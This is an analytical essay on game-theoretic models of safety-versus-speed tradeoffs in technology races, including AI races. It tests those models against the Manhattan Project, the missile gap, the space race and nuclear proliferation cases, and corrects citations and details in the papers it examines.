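# Capability Gaps and Risk-Taking in Technology Races: Formal Models, Experiments and the Stated Motives of Manhattan Project and Soviet Scientists

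## The claim about scientists' fear of rivals, and what would prove it

In a technology race, states, firms or laboratories each try to be the first to develop a technology that would give them a large advantage over the others. Some of these technologies are dangerous to develop as well as to use. A pathogen, for example, can escape from the laboratory studying it, and preventing this takes time and effort that a competitor could have put into winning. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice between safety and speed, often with artificial intelligence in mind, and have looked for real cases in twentieth-century weapons programmes. A common example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

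*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online November 2023, print 2024) claims that Manhattan Project scientists and Soviet biologists both stated that their rival's potential to catch up was "a driving factor encouraging them to favor performance over safety". The rival was Nazi Germany for the physicists and the United States for the biologists. If the claim is right, it is valuable evidence, because people in two secret programmes, in different countries and working on different weapons, would have given the same reason for taking risks. However, the only source the paper cites for the claim is a report by the philosopher Toby Ord, which does not support it.

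### Leaders, laggards and the gap between them

Suppose two drivers are racing along the same narrow road to a ferry with room for one more car. Each can brake for the bends or take them fast. Braking lowers the chance of a crash, which would block the road and stop both drivers from reaching the ferry, but it also lowers the driver's chance of getting the space. The safety-performance tradeoff is this choice between effort that makes a technology safer and effort that raises the chance of winning the race. A driver's capability is how fast the car could go if the driver took no care. The capability gap is the difference between the two drivers' capabilities. The driver with the faster car is the leader, and the other is the laggard.

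Drivers in a race may not know the gap between their cars. If the road winds through woods, each has to guess what the other is driving, and he takes the next bend based on that guess, the perceived gap. A driver who is alone on the road will still speed if he imagines a sports car just behind him. The American atomic scientists were in a similar position, since they had very little information about the German programme for most of the war.

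### Following the citation

The sentence about the scientists is a minor part of the article, and none of the theorems depends on whether it is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues needed a formula that turns the two sides' performance into chances of winning, and they chose one in which the size of the performance gap matters. They mention the scientists to show that the size of the gap matters in real races too.

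Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) covers the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese wartime programmes, and takes much of its material from two histories by Richard Rhodes. The account mostly stops in 1945, and the Soviet scientists in it are physicists, not biologists. At the end, Ord recommends other cases for study, including the space race, radar and the sequencing of the human genome, but not biological weapons.

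Emery-Xu and colleagues' draft of August 2023 has the same sentence with the same single citation, so the reference was not lost in typesetting. Perhaps they had another source in mind for the Soviet half. Elsewhere in the article they mention the closed cities where the Soviet biological weapons programme worked and an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Those facts are about secrecy and accidents, and they don't show what the biologists thought of the United States.

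Ord writes that many of the scientists who joined the American and British atomic programmes gave the same main reason, which was to get atomic weapons before Germany did. He cites Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists whose 1940 memorandum started the British programme. He also quotes Frisch's later explanation of why he had not dropped the idea, and Albert Einstein's 1947 remark in *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. These statements explain why someone would start work on a bomb or help others to start, but no scientist Ord quotes says that he gave up any safety precaution because of Germany.

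Ord discusses cutting corners on safety in a passage on artificial intelligence, where he relays an argument that rival teams in a winner-take-all race would be tempted to do so. He then describes the one episode that comes close to supporting the claim. In late 1942, after the Americans had started a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, some of them began to fear that Germany had done the same years earlier and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By the middle of 1943 they had begun theoretical work on such poisons themselves. They stopped when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely. A false belief about a rival's progress therefore led scientists to start dangerous work they might otherwise have left alone. But that work was on a second weapon, and Ord reports no loosening of precautions in their existing work.

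The phrase "catch up" also implies that the scientists thought they were ahead, but those in the poison episode feared that Germany was already ahead. This difference matters a great deal in the models, so a historian testing them has to know whether the scientists thought they were ahead or behind.

Two other passages in the article do not match Ord's account. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite him for the statement that American scientists, from around 1940, were going ahead without checking necessary calculations. Ord describes nearly the reverse for the best-known safety calculation. When the physicist Edward Teller suggested in the summer of 1942 that the heat of a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the group did further calculations at once. Ord complains that nobody outside the project reviewed them, which is a different fault. He does say the Americans failed to check some assumptions, such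 as the belief that a bomb would work with slow neutrons, but that mistake slowed their progress and had nothing to do with safety. The article also says that Einstein wrote of his regret to President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, almost two years before the *Newsweek* piece.

The claim could still be true despite the wrong reference, but it needs evidence of its own. Scientists may well have said such things in memoirs, interviews or documents that Ord had no reason to use.

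### From a fear to a hazard

The claim that fear of a rival made a programme less safe needs separate evidence for three things: that someone held a belief about the rival's progress, that this belief gave them a motive to hurry, and that because of the hurry someone decided to accept a hazard they would otherwise have refused. Evidence for the belief and the motive is much easier to find than evidence for the decision.

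A person can join a weapons programme out of fear of Germany and still be as careful as anyone. Even someone in a great hurry can stay careful if he can give up something other than safety, such as money. According to Ord, the Manhattan Project's leaders were shorter of time than of funds, so they worked on several methods of separating uranium at once, and on a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel. Spending reached about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. The project also used early closed-circuit television to build a plant where workers could separate plutonium from highly radioactive material from a distance. A real programme can sometimes spend money to go faster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability in advance, so in their model a state can go faster only by giving up safety.

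It is also hard to establish that fear of a German bomb led scientists to accept a hazard, because the claim is counterfactual. Everyone who handles explosives or plutonium accepts some danger, so the evidence has to show that the same people would have refused a particular danger if they had thought Germany was nowhere near a bomb. There was only one war to observe, so we can't compare their choices with and without that fear.

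The scientists who feared their rivals did not always make the decisions. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the American atomic work in its early years, told the scientists that their only job was to help make the bomb and that they were not to consider or suggest policy. If a general or a committee accepted a risk, a physicist's fear of Germany is weak evidence about why.

"Safety" is also ambiguous here. In the model, disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in an accident that harms every state equally, as a burning atmosphere would. A radiation overdose harms the technician who receives it. A programme could be reckless with its technicians but scrupulous about the atmosphere, or the other way round, so careless handling of plutonium is not by itself evidence about disaster risk.

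### What each kind of evidence can establish

A letter or memorandum from the time is the best evidence of what its writer believed about the rival, because the writer did not yet know how the race would end and could not adjust his account to fit. Frisch and Peierls were in this position in 1940 when they reasoned from the assumption that Germany had the weapon or would get it. Their memorandum is slightly weaker evidence of motive, because they were urging a government to act and the German threat was a very good argument for acting. It would be evidence about whether scientists accepted a hazard only if Frisch and Peierls had discussed a precaution and how much time it would take.

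Memoirs and interviews can supply reasons that nobody wrote down at the time. But by then the scientists knew that Germany had failed and knew about Hiroshima. They were also answering particular questions. People kept asking Frisch why he had not abandoned the project, and Germany is a natural answer to that, but it would be a much odder answer if they had asked why a test went ahead before somebody had finished a check.

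Recollections can also be unreliable. The American Institute of Physics warns readers of *Philip Morrison* (2002), an interview with a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, that people often remember the same event differently, and that later experiences, other people and their own feelings can change their memories. *Oral Histories Demonstrate The Limitations Of Memory*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, describes an obituary of a woman who remembered serving Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and his party on a train between Los Alamos and the Trinity test site, although no such train existed.

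Errors about responsibility matter more for this question. Robert Norris, the interviewer in the American Institute of Physics transcript, had written a book about General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. He told Morrison that Groves, in his memoir, blamed his own unclear instructions to a subordinate for the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons after the war. Norris had looked at the instructions and found them entirely clear. A stated motive, meaning the reason a participant gave for an action at the time or later, is evidence about why the action happened, but a historian may still conclude that the cause was something else.

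Recollections can also count against the claim. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking about the ignition problem that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If he did think so in 1942, he put safety ahead of beating Germany, at least for that one hazard. His account has the same weakness as any other later memory, but it would be inconsistent to trust Frisch and Einstein on their motives and dismiss Compton on his.

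Records of decisions can connect the belief, the motive and the hazard if they are detailed enough. The ideal document would show that officials knew of a hazard, had a safer option, knew roughly how many weeks it would add, and rejected it because of the rival. Such a document would be hard to find because officials settle many things in conversation and governments keep some records secret. In 2002, Norris mentioned a six-page memorandum that the government had still not released. It was about a meeting just after the Trinity test where Groves and Oppenheimer discussed whether to change the design of the next bombs.

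Financial records can also fail as evidence, because they may not list safety spending separately. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that American funding for safety fell relative to funding for performance as the bomb came closer, but they give no figures. The breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs in Ord's report has entries for the separation plants, the Los Alamos laboratory, special materials and even the bombers, but none for safety.

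Without the ideal document, a historian can still look at timing. If fear of Germany led the project to take fewer precautions, they should have improved as the fear went away. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. This makes it hard to treat fear of Germany as the whole explanation. The fear may still have had an effect earlier, since habit, deadlines and the war with Japan could all have kept the pace up after it faded.

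A model can show the conditions under which a competitor with certain aims and beliefs would gain by cutting safety, but it is not evidence that anyone did so. In the article's model, rivals who know that they are close cut safety sharply, and rivals who know that they are far apart compete less. This result helps historians see that "they feared Germany" is too vague to test, since fear of a rival just behind and fear of a rival far ahead could push a programme in opposite directions.

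Experiments come closest to supplying the missing counterfactual, because an experimenter can change one feature of a race, keep the rest the same and watch what people do. But the participants are not physicists at war, and the disasters are imaginary. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) write in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that direct empirical evidence "remains limited". Players in their game chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered predictions had failed. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it.

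## How the size of the gap sets safety when rivals choose at the same time

A simple model can show whether a rival just behind is more dangerous than one far ahead, at least when competitors act in their own interest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) for teams developing artificial intelligence, though they thought it could apply to any technology race where finishing first brings a large advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended it to races that depend partly on luck. In both versions, the competitors choose their level of safety at the same time and cannot change it afterwards.

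### Rivals who know each other's capability

Each team has a capability x, between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its performance is its capability minus its safety, x − s. The team with the higher performance wins and builds the technology. The technology works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody. The loser builds nothing, so its safety level doesn't affect the risk of disaster.

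A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η (eta) is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

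Suppose enmity is 0.9, the leader's capability is 1 and the laggard's is 0.55, so the capability gap Δ is 0.45. Both teams know all this. If the leader takes every precaution, its performance is 0, and the laggard can beat it with a safety level just under 0.55. The laggard does so because its payoff is then almost 0.55, compared with 0.1 if it lets the leader win. The leader then does better by cutting its own safety to get back in front, which gives the laggard a reason to cut further.

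The cutting stops when overtaking no longer pays. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard has to go just below s − Δ to win, and its payoff from doing so is about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − η)s. The two are equal when

s − Δ = (1 − η)s, which means s = Δ/η.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, capped at the maximum of 1. The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. In the example, the leader chooses 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.05. Both then perform at 0.5, and under the model's rules the leader wins the tie.

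Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. If the leader chose more safety, it would lose to a rival whose technology works one time in twenty, and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. If it chose less, it would still win, but with a more dangerous technology. The laggard could win by cutting its safety below 0.05, but its payoff would then be less than the 0.05 it already gets by losing. It would still get 0.05 if it chose more safety and lost, so it has no reason to prefer its current level. But if it did choose more safety, the leader could also be safer and still win, so the two choices would no longer be an equilibrium.

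With the same enmity, a gap of 0.09 gives the leader a safety level of 0.1, so the disaster risk is 0.9. A gap of 0.45 lowers the risk to 0.5. At a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe, because the laggard would have to take so much risk to overtake that it prefers to lose. At a gap of 0.09, the leader's expected payoff is 0.1 and the laggard's is 0.01. If both were completely safe, the leader would still win and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.1, ten times higher for each team. But the leader can't be that careful unless it can trust the laggard not to overtake.

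In this model, safety depends only on the ratio of the gap to the enmity, so reducing enmity works as well as widening the gap. Bova and colleagues study a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad. If the winner has to donate half, and the firms consider the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 effectively falls to about 0.56. The leader in the example then chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Adding competitors lowers safety because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five.

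### When luck also decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the smallest lead in performance wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this too strong for research, where a weaker team can stumble on the answer first. They write k for performance and give team i a chance of winning equal to

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in performance wins 60 per cent of the time at m = 4, 73 per cent at m = 10 and more than 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the teams' choices approach those in the original model.

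At ordinary values of m, most gaps have no simple formula for safety, but equal rivals do. Suppose both choose safety s, and one of them cuts it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and its payoff is ηs higher if it wins than if it loses. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its technology more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 2/(mη). With an enmity η of 0.9, equal rivals are completely safe up to a decisiveness m of about 2.2, because cutting safety raises their chance of winning too little to make up for the added danger. At m = 10 they choose a safety of only 0.22.

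A numerical solution of Emery-Xu and colleagues' equilibrium conditions, again with an enmity of 0.9, gives these disaster risks:

| Capability gap | m = 4 | m = 10 | m without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Close races become much more dangerous as decisiveness rises. But at a gap of 0.45, the risk is higher at m = 10 than in the limit. The leader is about as careful in both cases, but at m = 10 the laggard, whose safety level is only 0.18, wins about one race in five.

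A laggard with high enmity does not become careful even when it is hopelessly far behind. Its safety settles at 1 − η + 1/m, which is 0.2 when enmity (η) is 0.9 and decisiveness (m) is 10. It can only win by luck, and taking risks improves its odds a little and does it little harm. A gap known to be wide still makes the race safe, because the leader takes more care and nearly always wins.

They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an old one. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but the range was far narrower by 1942. Decisiveness is hard to measure from such estimates, because scientists can be certain that a bomb will work without knowing whether being a month ahead in the laboratory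 means finishing first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, as it might if both sides carry out dangerous tests. This raises the risk, partly because the loser is usually the less careful side. Both sides also take fewer precautions, because each side's precautions help it less when the other could cause the disaster anyway.

### Rivals who don't know the gap

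Under private information, a team knows its own capability but only the range from which its rival's is drawn, so the gap can't affect its choice. Suppose there are two teams, the better performer always wins, and each chooses safety equal to a fixed fraction a of its capability x. A team then beats any less capable rival, which happens with probability x/μ, so cutting safety by a small amount ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. The cut also lets it beat a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) higher than its own. The rival is in that range with probability ε/((1 − a)μ), and beating it raises the team's expected payoff by ηax. The gain equals the loss when a = 1/(1 + η), so safety is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.

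With an enmity of 0.9, a team of capability 0.19 chooses a safety level of 0.1, one of capability 0.95 chooses 0.5, and one of capability 1.9 or more chooses complete safety. The weakest teams cut safety most because they will probably lose the race, so they seldom suffer the consequences of their own carelessness. A strong team has much more at stake.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know even their own capability. In 2013 they thought AI developers were close to this position, because developers knew how much money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team then makes the same choice and expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by ε therefore lowers a team's expected payoff by ε/2 through the added risk of disaster, but raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The resulting safety level is μ/(2η) or 1, whichever is smaller.

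Their formulas give the following average disaster risks for two teams with an enmity of 0.9, when the better performer always wins:

| Upper limit of capability, μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether teams are safer knowing each other's capability or only their own depends on μ. When μ is large, precautions rarely decide who wins. If capabilities are public, the danger arises when the two teams are nearly equal, which is rare, so it falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ. If capabilities are private, a careless team can win only when both teams are weak, which is even rarer, so the danger falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ².

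Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of this comparison contains an error. They state that public information is more dangerous than private information when μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a square instead of the cube when μ is at least 1 + η. For example, at μ = 2 and an enmity (η) of 0.9, the printed condition implies that public information is safer, but the risk is 0.38 with public information and 0.30 without it.

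In any particular race, the effect of revealing capabilities depends on what the teams learn. A leader with capability 1 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.53. It lowers that level to 0.06 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.95, and raises it to complete safety if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.1.

With μ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, reports the winner's average safety as 0.69 with public information and 0.64 with private at m = 4, and as 0.53 and 0.55 at m = 7. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, but at 0.2 the private figures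 could not be below 0.77, so the enmity must be the 0.9 in its chart.) As decisiveness falls, luck matters more, and close rivals who know they are close soon see that cutting corners gains them little. Under private information, weak teams never learn that they are too far behind to compete, so they keep taking risks.

The harm from openness at high decisiveness is small in this example, at two percentage points for m = 7 and almost nothing in the limit. The harm is much larger when μ is 3. A government deciding whether to publish its capabilities would therefore need to know both how decisive the race is and how far apart competitors usually are, and it would have trouble estimating either.

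Everyone in these models chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a rival's choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out this limitation in the original model. Newer models drop the assumption of a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms see each other's internal progress after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, which is an argument for openness that a single-choice model can't include. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) keeps the capability gap and the logistic chance of winning but lets each country choose a moratorium.

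### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. They classify two as high risk, the race for intercontinental missiles (large gap, private information) and the space race (small gap, public information). They classify the other two as low risk, South Africa's nuclear weapons (small gap, private information) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (large gap, public information). In each case it matters whether anyone gave up a precaution or only built faster.

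The missile gap was the American belief, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence estimated that it could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, the estimate was that it would probably have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. Both figures are in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department, put the number at 10 to 25. It concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

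The analysts had good evidence about missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about production and deployment. According to the CIA history, they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed some. The agencies also disagreed, so the United States had several perceived gaps at once. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief thought the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, recalls that he only later understood that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.

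Two details in Emery-Xu and colleagues' account need correcting. They date the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast about turning out missiles like sausages to October 1957. He made it in a speech at the United Nations (Time, *The Thunderer Departs*) on 11 October 1960 (This Day in the 60s, *October 11, 1960*, 2006), so it can't have started an American programme that tested its first ICBM in 1958. They also write that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs when the Americans discovered their mistake. The official estimate of September 1961 was 10 to 25, but according to the CIA history that was still somewhat too high, so four may be close to the truth.

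In the model, a mistaken belief about the gap could greatly increase the risk of disaster. For example, suppose enmity is 0.9, decisiveness is 10 and one country is ahead by 0.9. If both countries know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.90 and the disaster risk is 0.18. If the leader wrongly believes it is behind by 0.9, it chooses the laggard's safety level of 0.20. Because it is still far ahead, it wins almost every time, and the disaster risk rises to about 0.80.

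Underestimating a rival can instead make everyone much safer, although the leader loses the race. Suppose the better performer always wins, and the true gap is 0.09 but the leader thinks it is 0.9. The leader takes every precaution. A laggard that knows the true gap then wins with a safety level just under 0.91, so the disaster risk is 0.09 instead of 0.9.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. They attribute the plan's failure to private information, since the Soviet Union never proved its claims. But proof might not have helped under their own model. In it, a country with high enmity that is certain it is far behind still chooses very little safety, and it cannot leave the race.

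They cite the growth in the number of missiles, from about 40 in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, as evidence of risk-taking. This shows fast building, but they mention no precaution that the Americans dropped to achieve it. Most of the increase also came after September 1961, by which time the estimates had fallen. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman missile alone. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) justified such forces by the need to plan for a "worst plausible case" and said that the country would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended. The false gap may have started the build-up, but it doesn't explain why the build-up went on for so long.

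There is better evidence of skipped precautions on the Soviet side. Later in the same month as Khrushchev's speech, a new missile called the R-16 exploded on its launch pad during preparations for a test. Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) describes the test as a rush job that killed nearly 100 people, and says the missile was intended as an answer to the American Atlas. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, people without essential duties should have left before the crew fuelled the missile. Several accounts say that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, and the chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, ignored the rules and stayed at the pad with about 150 others.

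This is a real case of people accepting a hazard during a race, in a country that was behind in deployed missiles. It is less clear that they were hurrying because of the Americans. Air & Space cites the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, who wrote that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule. An encyclopaedia article, *Nedelin catastrophe*, says Nedelin wanted a launch before the 7 November anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The explosion harmed only one side, so it was not a disaster in the model's sense.

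### The space race, South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to show what happens when rivals find out that they are close. In their account, the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised American policymakers in October 1957, and President Eisenhower then gave priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. The United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* shows that the government was better informed than this suggests. Before the launch of Sputnik, two National Intelligence Estimates had discussed when the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit. Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster later said that he didn't know that they were ever caught by surprise, "even on Sputnik". He recalled that Eisenhower's concern was what the satellite showed about Soviet missiles.

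Sputnik still changed what the public knew, and the Americans did hurry afterwards. A Vanguard rocket failed in December 1957, and the Army's Explorer 1, from a separate project, reached orbit the following January. A failed uncrewed launch wastes money and damages prestige, but it is not a disaster for both countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a sign that space races are dangerous, but it happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The deaths of three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire and of a cosmonaut on Soyuz 1, both in 1967, would be more relevant if records showed that managers had skipped a precaution because of the rival programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. The United States was spending money to move faster, as it had in the Manhattan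 Project.

South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. They write that it assembled its first "thermonuclear" weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The weapons were simple fission bombs, designed to fire one piece of enriched uranium into another. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it is much harder to make. The error makes South Africa look closer to the superpowers than it was.

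Classifying this as a small gap is doubtful even without the error. South Africa had six nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union had many thousands and had been building them for decades. Emery-Xu and colleagues may be right that secrecy kept other countries from reacting, since a country can't respond to a bomb it doesn't know about. The case is evidence that secrecy can keep a rival out of a race. But the researchers report nothing about the precautions in South Africa's laboratories and factories, so the case doesn't show how carefully a secret competitor works.

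The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also concerns who enters the race. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most of these states know they are too far behind to win, so they prefer to develop nuclear technology safely. The model can't produce this result because both sides are always in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that explaining why most states never tried to build a bomb would require a model in which states can stay out.

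They name Argentina and Brazil as states that could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to run the risk. Each was the other's most obvious rival, and the gap between them was much smaller than the gap between either one and a superpower. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and only later did they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In the model, close rivals who can see each other's progress are in the most dangerous position. Argentina and Brazil may have avoided that danger because their enmity had fallen, which in the model makes even a small gap safe.

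## When the side that is behind gambles, waits or gives up

Competitors in the models above choose their level of safety once, and then the race ends. In reality, a state with a half-understood technology can deploy it now or wait to learn more, at the risk of losing the race in the meantime. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this decision. It finds that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a fair chance of working.

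### A race in which each side can wait

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels. In every period, a state below level 3 has a chance α of moving up one level, and each state decides whether to deploy the technology and in which version. A state at level 1 has only a crude version. A state at level 2 can deploy a powerful version or a cautious one, which is no stronger than the crude version but which the state understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win at once without danger.

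Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no effect, in which case the race continues. The chance of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller δ₁ if it stays one level below that. The chance of no effect is σ₁ for the crude and cautious versions and a smaller σ₂ for the powerful one. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first. If their versions are equal, a coin toss decides which state goes first. The other state deploys only if the first deployment has no effect.

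One of Stafford and colleagues' charts uses δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.75. With σ₁ = 0.86, each deployment has these chances:

| Version | Wins | Disaster | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude (level 1) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Cautious (level 2) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Powerful (level 2) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if its rival wins, where e is enmity (η in the earlier models).

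### When the laggard gambles

A one-period simplification shows most of the laggard's reasoning. Suppose the laggard has one chance to deploy and is sure to lose if it waits. Waiting then gives it −e. If it deploys, there is a disaster with probability δ₀, and with probability σ₁ nothing happens and it loses anyway, so its expected payoff is −δ₀ − σ₁e. Deploying is better when

e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀.

The laggard gambles when enmity is above about 0.79 and waits when it is lower. At an enmity of 0.9, deploying has an expected payoff of −0.884, slightly better than the −0.9 from waiting. The laggard accepts an 11 per cent chance of disaster for a 3 per cent chance of winning because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, deploying has an expected payoff of −0.54 and waiting −0.5, so the laggard waits.

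Two states tied at level 2 have more to lose. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of −e/2. Deploying the cautious version is better than waiting only if e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁, which here means an enmity above about 0.14.

The full result compares a gap (one state at level 2, the other at level 1) with a tie at level 2. Stafford and colleagues prove that there is a threshold τ, somewhere between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, such that:

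- if e(1 − σ₁) is above τ, the gap is more dangerous than the tie;
- if e(1 − σ₁) is above 2δ₁ but not above τ, the tie is more dangerous than the gap;
- if e(1 − σ₁) is 2δ₁ or less, neither is dangerous, because both states wait until one has mastered the technology.

The proof requires δ₁ to be low enough, δ₀ to be in a middle range, and α to be either low enough or high enough. If δ₀ were too high, no laggard would gamble, and if it were too low, tied states would deploy their powerful versions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers' numerical calculations suggest the pattern is more general. Where the model has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest risk, so rivals who coordinate badly could face more risk.

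The proposition says which situation is more dangerous but not by how much. Solving the full model with the values above and α = 0.01 gives these disaster risks over the whole race:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | What the leader does | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | waits | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | waits | waits | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| 0.50 | waits | deploys the cautious version | 0.067 | 0.068 |
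| 0.90 | deploys the crude version | deploys the cautious version | 0.407 | 0.068 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the tie is more dangerous than the gap, as the proposition requires, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. At 0.9, the gap is six times as dangerous as the tie, and the laggard causes about nine-tenths of the disasters. The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79, as in the simplification, because knowledge grows so slowly in the example that a laggard who waits will almost certainly lose.

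A laggard can also be too weak to be dangerous. If its crude version almost never works, 1 − σ₁ is close to zero and gambling isn't worthwhile at any level of enmity. A state that starts far behind and gradually improves may therefore wait at first, gamble once its technology has some chance of working, and become careful again when it catches up.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two states, and also when an accident harms mainly the state that caused it. The R-16 explosion, which killed people only on the Soviet side, would count as a disaster in the second case. When a disaster would harm every state, the leader may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes one, a motive it loses if the laggard would harm only itself.

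### Why the two models disagree

Laggards with high enmity are careless in both kinds of model. Their carelessness does no harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the loser never builds anything, but in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard can deploy, fail to win and still cause a disaster.

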